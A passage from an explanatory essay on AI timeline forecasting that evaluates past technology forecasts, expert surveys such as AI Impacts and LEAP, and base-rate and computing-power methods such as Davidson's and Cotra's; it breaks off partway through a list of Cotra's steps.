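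Stating a forecast in numbers reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Another of Muehlhauser's examples is a 1972 forecast that the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air would reach 380 parts per million by 2000. It reached about 370, so the forecast was off by less than 3%. But the concentration was already about 327 in 1972, so the forecast implied a rise of 53 when the real rise was 43, an error of nearly a quarter. Whether the forecast counts as correct to within 5% therefore depends on whether the error is measured against the total concentration or the rise.

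In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) scored separately whether each predicted event had happened and whether it had happened on time. They also recorded how much they had to interpret each forecast before they could score it. Forecasts from government documents needed more interpretation than others but had similar success rates, which is some evidence that interpretation did not drive the results. Of nine attributes, only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Short-term forecasts were more accurate than long-term ones, and quantitative methods were more accurate than qualitative ones. Expert forecasts, however, had the highest number of predicted events that eventually happened. Fye and colleagues conclude that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen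 and that quantitative methods are best for predicting when.

This seems to favour quantitative methods for dating the replacement of human workers. However, forecasters can only extrapolate quantities that have been measured, and these may be easier to forecast by any method. Separating the effect of the method from that of the subject would require comparing expert and model forecasts of the same events. Counting a forecast as a success whenever the event eventually happens also rewards experts for predicting developments that are almost certain to come. By that standard, Simon's forecast would count as a success even if machines could not do all human work until 2085.

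Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti reached a more favourable verdict in *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon* (2018). They assessed forecasts from the 1990s about the military technology that would exist by 2020, and rated their overall accuracy as quite high by several measures. Using several measures makes the result depend less on one reading of a vague forecast. But predicting that a technology will exist by 2020 is easier than predicting when it will first appear, because the first prediction is also correct if the technology arrived in 2005. Armed forces can also make forecasts about their own equipment come true by paying for it.

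Muehlhauser concluded that all three studies have serious limitations. Most old forecasts came without probabilities, so a forecaster who was right half the time could have been well calibrated, if they were 50% sure of each forecast, or badly overconfident, if they were 90% sure. Most studies also had no baseline, such as a simple extrapolation or a poll of educated people, to show how hard the questions were. Without one, a good record may only reflect easy questions, such as whether the world's population will still exceed five billion in ten years. The forecasters often had little incentive to be accurate, since nobody planned to check their forecasts. Muehlhauser also commissioned a new study, Mullins (2018), *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, which set out to verify at least 400 forecasts, but he found its results hard to learn from for some of the same reasons. He concluded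 that the old exercises gave him little evidence either way about whether long-range forecasting works.

### Forecasts scored after 25 years

The research that came closest to meeting Muehlhauser's standards was by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. In 1988 and 1997, he asked people for the probability of political events up to 25 years ahead. The questions were about which countries would openly become nuclear powers and which would see their borders change or a region secede. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) scored the answers once the 25 years were over. The samples were small, with 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and people spent only about a minute on each country.

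The researchers used the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gave an event a 90% chance scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if it happened and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it didn't, while one who always says 50% scores 0.25. The researchers also scored two simple rules. The first is to predict that nothing will change. The second is to give every country the same probability, equal to how often such changes actually occurred, which nobody could have known in advance.

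| Average Brier score | Nuclear, 5 years | Nuclear, 10 years | Nuclear, 25 years | Borders, 5 years | Borders, 10 years | Borders, 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists in the topic | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Other forecasters | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Same probability for all | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| No change | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.23 |

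Over five years, the nuclear specialists did no better than the rule of predicting no change, but over 25 years they did much better than either rule. On average, they had given countries that became nuclear powers a 72% probability of doing so, and those that didn't 9%. The other forecasters had given 52% and 13%. Specialists in border disputes had no such advantage over other forecasters, although both groups beat the simple rules. Some long-range forecasts are therefore informative, but expertise in a subject doesn't guarantee that they will be.

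Tetlock's team tried to prevent vagueness by fixing the criteria in advance. A country counted as a new nuclear power only if it officially declared that it had the weapons and had carried out at least one verifiable test. Some outcomes were still open to dispute, so the researchers scored them both ways. Treating India as a declared nuclear power ten years before its 1998 tests left the five-year scores the same after rounding. Treating the China-India border as changed raised the 25-year border scores from 0.15 to 0.17 for both specialists and others. The comparison between the two groups did not change because the questions left little room for interpretation.

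These results are encouraging for long-range forecasting in general but less so for forecasts about AI. The researchers deliberately chose things that change slowly and rarely, which they admit made success easier. The nuclear specialists were also good at picking out the risky countries from a list of about twenty, which is a different task from estimating the date of a single event, such as the replacement of all human workers.

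A single surprise could also have reversed the ranking. The nuclear specialists thought nuclear war was less likely in the next 10 or 25 years than the others did, and they scored better because none occurred. If one had broken out between 1997 and 2007, they would have scored 0.85 on that question, worse than the others' 0.73.

### Recent forecasts about AI

Unlike Simon, forecasters have often underestimated AI progress in the short-range forecasts that have now come due. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of how well AI would do on several benchmarks. On MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, the forecasters expected the best model to solve about 13% by June 2022, but it solved about 50%. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical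 Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave it an 8.6% chance. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. In 2026 the institute wrote that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert on its LEAP panel is substantially underestimating progress.

These forecasts are easy to check because a benchmark produces a number and an olympiad has a published threshold for gold. But the misses are less independent than they look. Someone who underestimates how fast developers will improve their models will be wrong on ten benchmarks at once, which is closer to one mistake than ten. Developers can also optimize directly for a benchmark, whereas much paid work has no answer key. And some forecasts of near-term progress have been too optimistic, including those in *AI 2027*, as its forecasters' own grading shows.

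### From two years to twenty

An expert who underestimates next year's AI may still predict full automation too early. Two forecasters could both predict next year's score on a test of office tasks exactly, but disagree about how much office work an AI with a perfect score could do. If one thinks it could do 99% and the other thinks 60%, the first may expect AI to be able to do all office work by 2030 and the second by 2060. Their accurate short-range forecasts are no evidence of which assumption is right.

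The obstacles may also change. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish progress that takes "grind", meaning hard work and money, from progress that takes a new insight. Project managers can estimate grind fairly well, but mathematicians rarely try to predict when someone will prove the Riemann hypothesis, which has been open since the nineteenth century. Over a year or two, developers may be able to improve AI mostly by grind. If replacing the last human workers takes a new insight, a good record of forecasting next year's models won't help anyone predict when that insight will come. Even without such an obstacle, a small error in the assumed rate of progress causes a larger error in the forecast as the lead time grows.

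Skill at short-range forecasting may still help at longer ranges. Tetlock and colleagues found that accuracy fell more slowly as the time horizon grew for nuclear weapons, where specialists already had an advantage at five years, than for borders, where they had none. But they compared only two topics. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) reports that longer time horizons did not reduce accuracy in Open Philanthropy's forecasts about its own grants. Its staff may be good at long-range forecasting, or they may ask easier questions about distant years.

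Scoring many twenty-year AI forecasts, each giving a probability for a clearly defined event, would measure their accuracy directly. But Sarma and colleagues note that the field lacks resolved forecasts for checking calibration, meaning whether events given a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time. A twenty-year forecast made today can't be scored until 2046.

### Why failed dates don't make today's dates too early

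Until machines can do all human work, a forecast of when they will can be proven wrong only if it was too early. Someone who said in 1965 that it would take until 2200 may turn out to be much further from the truth than Simon, but nobody can show that yet. Every forecast proven wrong so far would be too early whether the true date is 2030 or 2130, so Simon's failure doesn't show that people who now predict full automation by 2030 or 2040 are also too early.

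Fye and colleagues found that, for technologies that did arrive, forecasters overestimated the time required as often as they underestimated it. This is a reason to doubt that technology forecasters usually predict arrival too early, though it may not hold for AI.

A failed forecast is evidence against the reasoning that produced it. Simon extrapolated from a few impressive programs to all human work without measuring how much of that work the programs still couldn't do, and forecasts made the same way today deserve the same distrust. His failure is little evidence against a forecaster who does measure this, though that forecaster may be wrong for other reasons. Armstrong and Sotala conclude that people should greatly increase the uncertainty in any AI timeline. For someone whose median date is 2050, a wider range makes a date as late as 2100 more likely, but it can also make a date as early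 as 2030 more likely.

Suppose machines first become able to do all human work in 2040, and a man has predicted every year since 1960 that this will happen within twenty years. His sixty forecasts from 1960 to 2019 were wrong, but those since 2020 have been right. A listener who dismissed these later forecasts because of his record would be wrong about the date. Still, they are no better justified than the earlier ones, because he learned nothing between 2019 and 2020.

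## What do surveys of experts and forecasters show?

A survey pools the forecasts of hundreds or thousands of people, so the result doesn't depend on any one person's record. In the latest round of the best-known series of surveys of AI researchers, the median dates were 2042 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and 2098 for full automation of labor (FAOL). Both dates are calculated from the researchers' answers, and it is possible that few researchers named either year. Newspapers still often quote the earlier date as what "experts think".

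### From a question to a headline

Katja Grace leads the survey series at the research group AI Impacts and explains its methods in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Her team writes to everyone it can reach who published in the previous year at leading AI venues, which numbered two in 2022 and six since 2023 (five conferences and a journal). The team pays respondents, $50 each in 2023, and keeps the invitation vague so that people worried about AI are not especially likely to answer. In 2023, 2,778 people replied, or 15%. Portfolio reports that for the latest round, in December 2024, the team wrote to 19,874 addresses and got 2,052 replies, about 10%. Removing people invited by mistake left 1,580.

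A low response rate matters only if the people who reply hold different views from those who don't. Grace's team checked for some of these differences in 2023. Researchers with an undergraduate degree from Asia were only 84% as likely to respond as the average researcher, and they expected HLMI sooner, so their lower response rate makes the published date slightly too late. Staff of the leading AI companies, who know the newest models best, are probably also underrepresented. The invitation list was built from papers published at the six venues, where those companies now publish less, so it misses many of their staff whatever the response rate.

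Half the respondents estimate in how many years the event will have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having happened (the "fixed-probabilities" wording). The other half estimate how likely the event is within 10, 20 and 40 years, with 50 instead of 40 for FAOL (the "fixed-years" wording). The team fits a gamma curve to each person's three answers, then averages everyone's curves. The headline date is the year in which the average curve reaches 50%.

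In 2023 the median answers to the first wording for HLMI were 5, 20 and 50 years. A gamma curve passes very close to those three points, but it has only two adjustable parameters, so it can't match every set of three. This misrepresents some respondents. Adamczewski found one who gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but whose fitted curve gave 99.98%. When he refitted all the answers with curves that pass exactly through the three points, the overall result barely changed.

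The averaging matters more. If three researchers put the chance of HLMI by 2040 at 5%, 20% and 80%, their average is 35% but the median answer is 20%. For FAOL, Adamczewski found that the 2023 respondents' curves split into two camps at 2080 and 2100, one near 0% and the other near 100%. The average reaches 50% soon after 2100, though hardly any respondents would themselves put the chance near 50% at that point.

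### Four rounds of answers

The team has kept these questions almost unchanged since 2016. The FAOL dates up to 2023 come from Grace and colleagues, and the other dates from Portfolio.

| Survey year | HLMI median | Lead time | FAOL median | Lead time | Gap between medians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 years | 2136 | 120 years | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 years | 2164 | 142 years | 105 years |
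| 2023 | 2047 | 24 years | 2116 | 93 years | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 years | 2098 | 74 years | 56 years |

(Grace and colleagues give 2060 for HLMI in 2022, a difference of one year that changes nothing here.)

The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) has moved earlier in every round of the survey, with the largest shift between 2022 and 2023. The survey also expanded from two venues to six in 2023, but that doesn't explain the shift, because respondents from the four new venues gave similar answers to the rest. The release of ChatGPT between the two surveys probably explains part of the shift.

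The size of the jump is harder to interpret. Both surveys asked about 32 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song, and the dates for these moved one year earlier on average, while HLMI moved 13 years earlier and FAOL 48. Of 18 tasks that the team had asked about in 2016, 15 had later dates in the newer surveys, although HLMI had an earlier one. These forecasts don't strictly contradict each other, because HLMI depends on the hardest tasks, which may not be among those 18. But the pattern would be odd if many respondents were working out the date for all tasks from their dates for particular ones.

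Part of the 48-year shift arises because the FAOL curve is so flat that small changes in opinion move the median a long way. In Adamczewski's reconstruction of the 2023 results, the curve rises from 20% in 2051 to 50% in 2110, or about half a percentage point a year. If everyone's probabilities were five points higher, the median would come about a decade earlier.

### The gap between HLMI and FAOL

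Since occupations consist of tasks, FAOL should come no later than HLMI, but the respondents put it 56 years later. The team randomly assigns the two questions to different people, so no respondent had to reconcile the two dates.

Grace and colleagues wrote that they did not know what caused the gap in the 2023 results, and Portfolio reports that the cause is still unclear in the latest round. The 2023 answers allow at least a rough test of several explanations.

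The gap between HLMI and FAOL appears in the raw answers, so the curve fitting is not its main cause. Among people asked for the chance within 20 years, the median answer was 30% for HLMI and 2% for FAOL. The fitting does affect the number of years between the two medians. Nobody with the fixed-years wording gave a probability for FAOL beyond 50 years, and the median answer at 50 years was only 10%. For most of these people, the year in which their chance reaches 50% therefore depends on the shape of the gamma curve. This makes the 20-year probabilities a more reliable description of the disagreement than the 69-year gap between the medians.

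The difference in conditions can't explain much of the gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts either. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that no major disruption holds up science, so a respondent who fears a war or a ban could reasonably give FAOL a lower probability. But the average probability of reaching each within 20 years was 34.7% for HLMI and 12.3% for FAOL. Even if a disruption made full automation by then impossible, respondents would need to think a disruption was about 65% likely to explain the difference.

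Perhaps people think of an occupation as more than its tasks. A surgeon, for example, also takes responsibility for a patient. Or they may hear "automation of labor" and forecast when automation will be adopted rather than when it will be possible. But asking about an occupation doesn't always produce a very late date. The median respondent to the fixed-years wording thought retail salespeople's jobs were 50% likely to be automatable by 2043. Retail sales is an easy case, though, and answers for harder jobs could differ.

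The step-by-step lead-in looks to me like the best candidate.

Before estimating a date for FAOL, respondents estimated when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated. They then named an occupation they expected to be among the last automated, and estimated a date for that too. When they reached the question about "all occupations", they had therefore already given a date for a hard case, and FAOL could hardly come earlier. People who got the HLMI question had no such prompt, and may have pictured typical tasks instead of the ones hardest to automate.

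If this is right, the later date is the more carefully considered one. But the lead-in could also distort the answers, because someone who has just said 20, 40 and 80 years may feel that "all" needs a larger number. The team could test whether the lead-in causes the later dates by giving the HLMI group a matching one, in which they name and date the task they expect to be last. If their dates then moved into the next century, the lead-in would be the cause. Another experiment would have to show whether it makes people think harder or only raises their numbers.

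### Do the respondents have a method?

Respondents give different dates for the same event depending on whether they are asked to supply years or probabilities. In 2023, those asked for years gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 17 years, while those asked for probabilities gave it a 50% chance within 34 years. Someone who had worked out a forecast beforehand could use it to answer either question consistently, so the difference suggests that many respondents had no such forecast and produced numbers to suit the question. Adamczewski calls expert opinion divided, but accepts that a purist might call it unstable or even undefined.

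Grace and colleagues tried a third approach, which comes closer to a stated method. They asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they started working in it. If a researcher thinks her area has covered a third of the distance in ten years, it would need another twenty at the same pace. The median projection was 19 years, close to the 24 years for HLMI and far below the 93 for FAOL.

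That agreement is some evidence that the HLMI answers reflect a rough sense of the pace of research. But the calculation ignores acceleration, and 60% of respondents said their area had progressed faster in the second half of their time in it. The calculation also estimates when each area will reach human-level performance separately, whereas HLMI requires that even the slowest area has reached it.

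The HLMI question supplies three of the five parts of a stated method: a defined event, a measure of uncertainty and a condition. Anyone can also check how the team averaged 1,580 sets of answers to get 2042. But the survey doesn't give the evidence each researcher used or the rule that led from it to the answer, so a reader who doubts that date can't recalculate the individual forecasts behind it.

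### Ranges instead of a single year

Adamczewski's report, published by AI Impacts, proposes replacing the headline forecast with a 20% chance that full automation will be feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. To get these figures, he gave equal weight to the answers about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL), and took the median probability for each year instead of the average.

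He also wants the spread of individual answers shown, and it is wide. For 2048, the middle half of respondents gave probabilities from 1% to 60%, and for 2103 from 25% to 100%. The charts in the original paper have a narrow band around the average curve, which a casual reader could mistake for this spread. The band is a 95% confidence interval for the average, so it narrows as more people answer, even if they disagree as much as before. A band wide enough to hold 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the whole chart.

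Adamczewski merges the two questions because readers mostly hear about only one of them. He looked at 20 articles that cite the 2023 survey and found seven that gave a date for either event. Six gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both. That is a real problem, but merging is a doubtful way to fix it. The combined curve has a median of 2073, a compromise between two answers that can't both be right. If the lead-in made people think harder, adding the HLMI answers makes the forecast worse. Adamczewski is very confident about showing the spread but only moderately confident about merging.

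In the 2023 data, the average probability rises from 20% to 80% between 2031 and 2110 for HLMI, and between 2051 and 2843 for FAOL. The year 2843 is not a useful date for planning. It is so late because a minority of respondents gave FAOL very low probabilities even in the distant future, which keeps the average below 80% for centuries.

### Panels, tournaments and forecasting platforms

AI researchers are experts on AI but not necessarily on forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel, LEAP, also includes economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), it aims to record why people hold their views as well as what they believe. In the wave run from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the median date for AGI was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert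 thought 80% likely. An expert who answered 2050 and 80% would therefore put the chance of AGI by 2050 at only 40%.

These dates are hard to reconcile with the AI Impacts survey. LEAP's AGI is in most respects the easier target, since it excludes physical work and is allowed to cost more than a human worker. Yet the researchers' date for HLMI is eight years earlier, and they gave it before the progress of 2025 and early 2026. LEAP's comparison with a 90th-percentile professional may be stricter than HLMI's with "human workers", but that difference seems too small to explain LEAP's later date. The choice of respondents and the level of detail in the definition probably matter more. A respondent who reads a long list of requirements may notice more ways for AI to fall short.

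LEAP also had a problem with the wording of a question about which of three scenarios, from slow to rapid progress, would best describe AI in 2030. As *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) points out, the institute asked what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario, then reported the answers as the scenarios' probabilities. A panelist who was certain that progress would be moderate, but expected 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario, would have answered 23% for rapid progress. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute corrected the wording.

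The AGI dates don't contain this error, because the panelists gave a probability that a majority would agree. But the dates are still partly forecasts of opinion, because a panelist who expects her colleagues to keep raising their standards will give a later date than she would for the AI itself.

The institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) of 2022 put much more emphasis on participants' reasoning. Its 169 participants, about half of them superforecasters, first made forecasts alone. They then joined teams, debated, wrote rationales and read those of other teams. The superforecasters gave AGI roughly a 20% chance by 2050 and 75% by 2100, on a question that would be resolved by the philosopher Nick Bostrom affirming that AGI existed. The rationales show which considerations people relied on, but months of debate did little to reduce the disagreement between experts and superforecasters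 about the risks of AI. Nobody can score a forecast for 2100 soon enough to reward it, so the organisers rewarded people for predicting what other participants would forecast. This encourages careful thought about other people's arguments, but a forecaster can also do well by knowing the prevailing opinion.

On Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, users can update their forecasts at any time. In late July 2026, the median forecast was August 2028 for "weakly general AI", from about 1,800 forecasters, and October 2032 for the "first general AI system", from about 1,900. Each question depends on a fixed list of tests. The list for the second question includes holding a long conversation in which the AI must pass for human, answering exam questions, solving programming problems and assembling a model car. Sarma and colleagues note that forecasts on such questions have fallen from about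 50 years away to about five, even where the tests include robotics. But a machine could pass all these tests and still be unable to rewire a house or run a nursery, so the 2032 date is not a forecast of when AI could replace all human workers.

| Source | Event | Forecast | Reasons | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | HLMI and FAOL | Medians of 2042 and 2098 | Not required for the dates | None |
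| LEAP, April–May 2026 | AGI, non-physical work only | Medians of 2050 (experts) and 2047 (superforecasters), if before 2100 | Collected | Yes, as questions resolve |
| XPT, 2022 | AGI, by Bostrom's judgment | About 20% by 2050 and 75% by 2100 (superforecasters) | Written and debated in teams | Accuracy on short-range questions, predictions of other forecasts on long-range ones |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | Two lists of tests | Medians of 2028 and 2032 | Optional | Yes, once a question resolves |

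Scoring has so far revealed little about the accuracy of AGI date forecasts, because none of those questions has resolved, but forecasts about nearer events can be checked sooner. The Forecasting Research Institute tracks its panelists' accuracy over time, according to a Bloomberg article that Insider.gr published in Greek, and some of the early results are poor. In the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best score on a hard programming benchmark to reach 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached that score soon after the survey closed.

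Newer polls don't replace the AI Impacts data. Playtech's Romanian report *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* gives the results of an October 2026 poll of 103 researchers by the news site Cybernews. About 22% thought AGI already existed, another 24% expected it within two years, and 52% thought it would take a fundamental breakthrough. The sample was small, and the poll defined AGI as matching a well-trained person on a wide range of intellectual tasks, which is far less demanding than doing all human work.

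### Does averaging cancel the errors?

People who average forecasts usually argue that individual errors cancel. This is their reply to the objection that none of the people surveyed knows when AI will be able to do all work, and that averaging a thousand guesses only produces another guess. In 1907 the statistician Francis Galton reported on 787 guesses of the weight of an ox at a livestock fair. Many were far off, but the middle guess was within 1% of the true weight.

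Averaging cancels errors only if they are independent of each other. If individual dates miss the truth by about 30 years in random directions, the average of 1,580 of them will typically miss by 30/√1,580 years, or about nine months. But if all the respondents also share a bias of 20 years, the average will be about 20 years off, and surveying another 10,000 people with the same bias won't correct it. The visitors to the fair could see the ox, and many of them had handled cattle whose weight they later learned. AI researchers have no earlier case of full automation to learn from, and they read the same papers and try the same models, so they may share a bias.

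The framing effects show that shared errors are large. Grace's team assigned the wordings at random, so the groups should have held much the same views, and each group had hundreds of people, enough for individual errors to cancel out. The averages still differed by 17 years between the two ways of asking about HLMI, and by 69 years between HLMI and FAOL. At least one answer in each pair must be badly wrong, and the survey can't show which.

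Grace, of AI Impacts, concedes that the researchers' forecasts vary so much that most must be fairly inaccurate, though the group as a whole may not be. Her stronger argument is that people can't avoid guessing. A government deciding how to fund retraining is already assuming some date for automation, and the estimates of a large, informed group are often better than the decision-maker's unstated guess. That is a good reason to consult the survey, and Grace recommends treating its numbers as rough estimates.

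The change between rounds deserves more trust than any single date, because any bias from the wording should be similar in each round. Researchers now expect HLMI much sooner than they did in 2016. Sarma and colleagues find the same shift toward earlier dates in surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power, and they think that agreement across independent methods strengthens the evidence. But the methods are less independent than that suggests, because the people who answer surveys, trade on forecasts and build models all saw ChatGPT, and many of them read each other's forecasts. If one impressive product led all three groups to bring their dates forward, their agreement adds little evidence beyond the product itself.

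## Can past inventions or computing power yield a date?

Surveys record what AI researchers believe, but few respondents explain how they reached their dates. Two other methods start from evidence that anyone can inspect. A base-rate forecast starts from how long people took to achieve other ambitious goals. A computing-power forecast estimates how much computation an AI would need to match a person and when developers will have that much. The best-known versions came from two researchers at Open Philanthropy. Ajeya Cotra used computing power in 2020 to reach a median date of 2052, and a year later Tom Davidson used base rates to reach a median after 2100.

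### The chance of success after seventy years of failure

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth conference that founded AI as a field. Each year this person learns how much effort has gone into AI research and that nobody has built AGI yet, but nothing about what AI can do. Davidson asks what probability this person should assign to AGI arriving by a given year. By AGI he means software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well and as cheaply as any human, so his forecast leaves out physical work.

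According to a rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, if *n* attempts have all failed, the next has a 1/(*n* + 2) chance of success. If each year counts as one attempt, the 64 failed years up to 2020 give a chance of 1/66 for the following year and about 20% by 2036. Davidson rejects this result because the same rule would have given the Dartmouth researchers a 50% chance of building AGI in their first year and a 91% chance within ten.

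He therefore starts from a much lower first-year chance, 1/*N*, which he takes from the history of other projects. In the simplest version, *n* years of failure reduce the chance for the next year to 1/(*N* + *n*). If *N* is 300, the 70 years from 1956 to 2026 reduce it only from 1 in 300 to 1 in 370. The chance that the next ten years all fail is then

369/370 × 370/371 × … × 378/379 = 369/379,

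because each numerator cancels the denominator before it. That leaves a chance of 10/379, or 2.6%, that AGI arrives by 2036. In general, the chance of success within *m* more years is *m*/(*N* − 1 + *n* + *m*). If *N* is 100, it comes to 10/179, or 5.6%.

The formula also gives a median date, but it is of little use for planning. The chance of success reaches 50% after another *N* − 1 + *n* years, which means 2395 if *N* is 300 and 2195 if *N* is 100. Each further year without AGI moves the median two years later, because a year has passed and the expected wait is a year longer. The method is more useful for estimating the probability of AGI within the next decade or two.

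The choice of starting year has a modest effect on the forecast. Davidson also considers starting in 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to the brain's became affordable. That leaves only 26 failed years to count and raises the ten-year chance of AGI from 2.6% to 3.0% if *N* is 300, or from 5.6% to 7.4% if *N* is 100. The effect is modest because someone who already expected AGI to take centuries learns little from a few more decades of failure.

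### Which inventions count?

The answer depends mostly on *N*, and *N* depends on which past projects AGI resembles. Davidson uses four reference classes. The last column of the table shows the results of applying the formula above to his first-year chances, with 70 failed years.

| Reference class | First-year chance | Chance within the next ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | At least 1/3000; cautious estimate 1/300; optimistic estimate 1/50 | At least 0.3%; 2.6%; 7.8% |
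| Transformative technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | At most 1/100, or 1/300 on a stricter view | At most 5.6%, or 2.6% |
| Developments that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Below 4.8% |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | About 4.0% |

Davidson considers the first class the most relevant. He lists 11 successes in fields such as physics, medicine and transport, with a median completion time of 75 years. That median would imply a first-year chance of 1 in 76, but his cautious estimate is much lower because the list leaves out projects that failed or are still unfinished. The second class serves as a check on the whole approach. If scientists are working on ten transformative technologies and the method implies that several will arrive within a decade, the first-year chances must be too high.

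The third class has very few members. Davidson assumes two past transformations and concedes that perhaps no past development has had an impact comparable to AGI's. The data are best for mathematical conjectures, but he considers that class the least informative because proving a theorem probably has little in common with building AGI.

The main objection to the method is that whoever chooses the class largely chooses the answer. The most optimistic first-year chance in the table gives a ten-year probability 24 times as high as the most pessimistic. A sceptic could add fusion power, which physicists have pursued since the 1950s, and an optimist could add powered flight. Davidson admits that all his arguments for the first-year chance are fairly weak, that he chose classes from which he could get a number, and that his reviewers suggested others. He settles on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100,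 with 1/300 as his central estimate. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), an explanation of the method by a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, also warns that the choice of classes makes a very big difference to the conclusions.

The method still rules out some arguments. In Davidson's framework, AI researchers' often-cited failure to deliver human-level AI after decades of promises only lowers the annual chance of AGI from 1/300 to 1/370. Anyone who puts the chance for the next ten years far below 2% must have assumed, before counting those failures, that AGI would probably take many centuries from 1956, and needs a reason for that assumption.

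### Counting effort instead of years

Treating each year as one attempt gives a year in the late 1950s, when a few dozen researchers worked on AI, the same weight as a year now, when many thousands do. Davidson therefore also tries counting each 1% increase in the total number of researcher-years as an attempt, or each 1% increase in the computation used for the largest AI system. By the computation measure, a year counts as about ten attempts if its largest system uses 10% more computation than the previous year's, and about 139 if it uses four times as much.

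Davidson's central estimate for AGI by 2036 is 4% if he counts calendar years, 8% if he counts researcher-years and 15% if he counts computation. The last two are higher because the number of researchers and the amount of computation have grown so fast. He gives each version an initial weight of 30% and reserves the last 10% for the possibility that AGI is impossible. His overall estimate, made in 2021, is 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Other assumptions he finds plausible give 1% to 18% by 2036 and 5% to 35% by 2100.

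All these figures leave out what AI can already do. In 2021 Davidson listed this as a reason his near-term probabilities were too high, since the best AI of the time was nowhere near AGI. By 2026 the omission probably makes them too low, because AI can now do much more, including writing most of Anthropic's code.

Davidson meant his result as a starting point to combine with such evidence. A reader might start with the 2.6% chance of AGI by 2036 and think AI's present abilities are ten times as likely if AGI is less than ten years away as if it isn't. Her probability would then rise to about 21%. Starting with 5.6% would raise it to about 37%, and starting with 2.6% but using a factor of 30 would raise it to about 45%. The result depends on both the base rate and the factor, and she can't get the factor from the history of other inventions.

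### How far has each field come?

The economist Robin Hanson, who had worked as an AI researcher from 1985 to 1993, based his estimate on the past pace of AI research. In *AI Progress Estimate* (Hanson, 2012), he asked how much of the distance to human-level ability AI had covered in the previous twenty years. For the areas he knew best, which deal with probability, he guessed 5 to 10%. At that pace, the whole distance would take 200 to 400 years. He concluded that there was probably at least a century to go, and maybe many centuries.

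Over the next five years Hanson asked about 15 specialists the same question. He asked about each field as people had conceived it twenty years earlier, because a field that redefines itself around its successes seems to have progressed more than it has. Many answered between 5 and 10%, but answers varied by subject. Wendy Hall said less than 1% for computer-assisted training, Claire Cardie said 20% for natural language processing, and Boi Faltings said that constraint satisfaction (finding solutions that meet a set of rules) had passed human level twenty years before. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* extrapolated the answers and got a median of 372 years from 2020, or 2392.

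The same calculation on Grace's 2016 survey of AI researchers gave only 36 years. Experience seems to explain part of the difference, because Hanson had asked only people with at least twenty years in their field. Answers from the eight such people in the 2016 survey implied 142 years, while answers from those with less than ten years' experience implied 24. If progress has sped up, veterans are averaging over slow early decades, and the newcomers' figure is closer to the current pace. But newcomers may also overrate the advances they happened to see. AI Impacts doesn't settle which explanation is right, and a sample of eight veterans is too small to do so.

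These dates are also for the median field, not the slowest. Thore Husfeldt told Hanson that work on explanations people can understand had covered less than 0.5% of the distance in twenty years. At that rate, the full distance would take more than 4,000 years.

The larger problem is the assumption that a field progresses at a constant rate. AI Impacts' *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?* raises the possibility that people who say "5%" expect that share to grow exponentially. If the share doubled every five years, a field at 5% would reach 100% in under 22 years, compared with another 380 at a constant rate. The most impressive system Hanson saw at a conference in 2012 wrote sentences about short videos, and judges rated 27% of them as true. General-purpose AI models now describe videos routinely. Someone who had extrapolated progress on that task in a straight line from 2012 would have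 badly misjudged when this would happen.

### From brains to a date

Cotra's report, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, measures the distance in computation rather than years. TAI stands for transformative AI, whose effect on the world would be at least comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. The unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation by a computer. Nature has already produced one general intelligence, so the computation that went into it may indicate how much engineers will need. The method has four steps:

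1. Estimate how much computation it would take to train such an AI. Cotra used several comparisons with biology, which she called anchors, and gave each a weight.
2. Project how much computation developers will be able to afford. This depends on how fast its price falls and how much more they are willing to spend.
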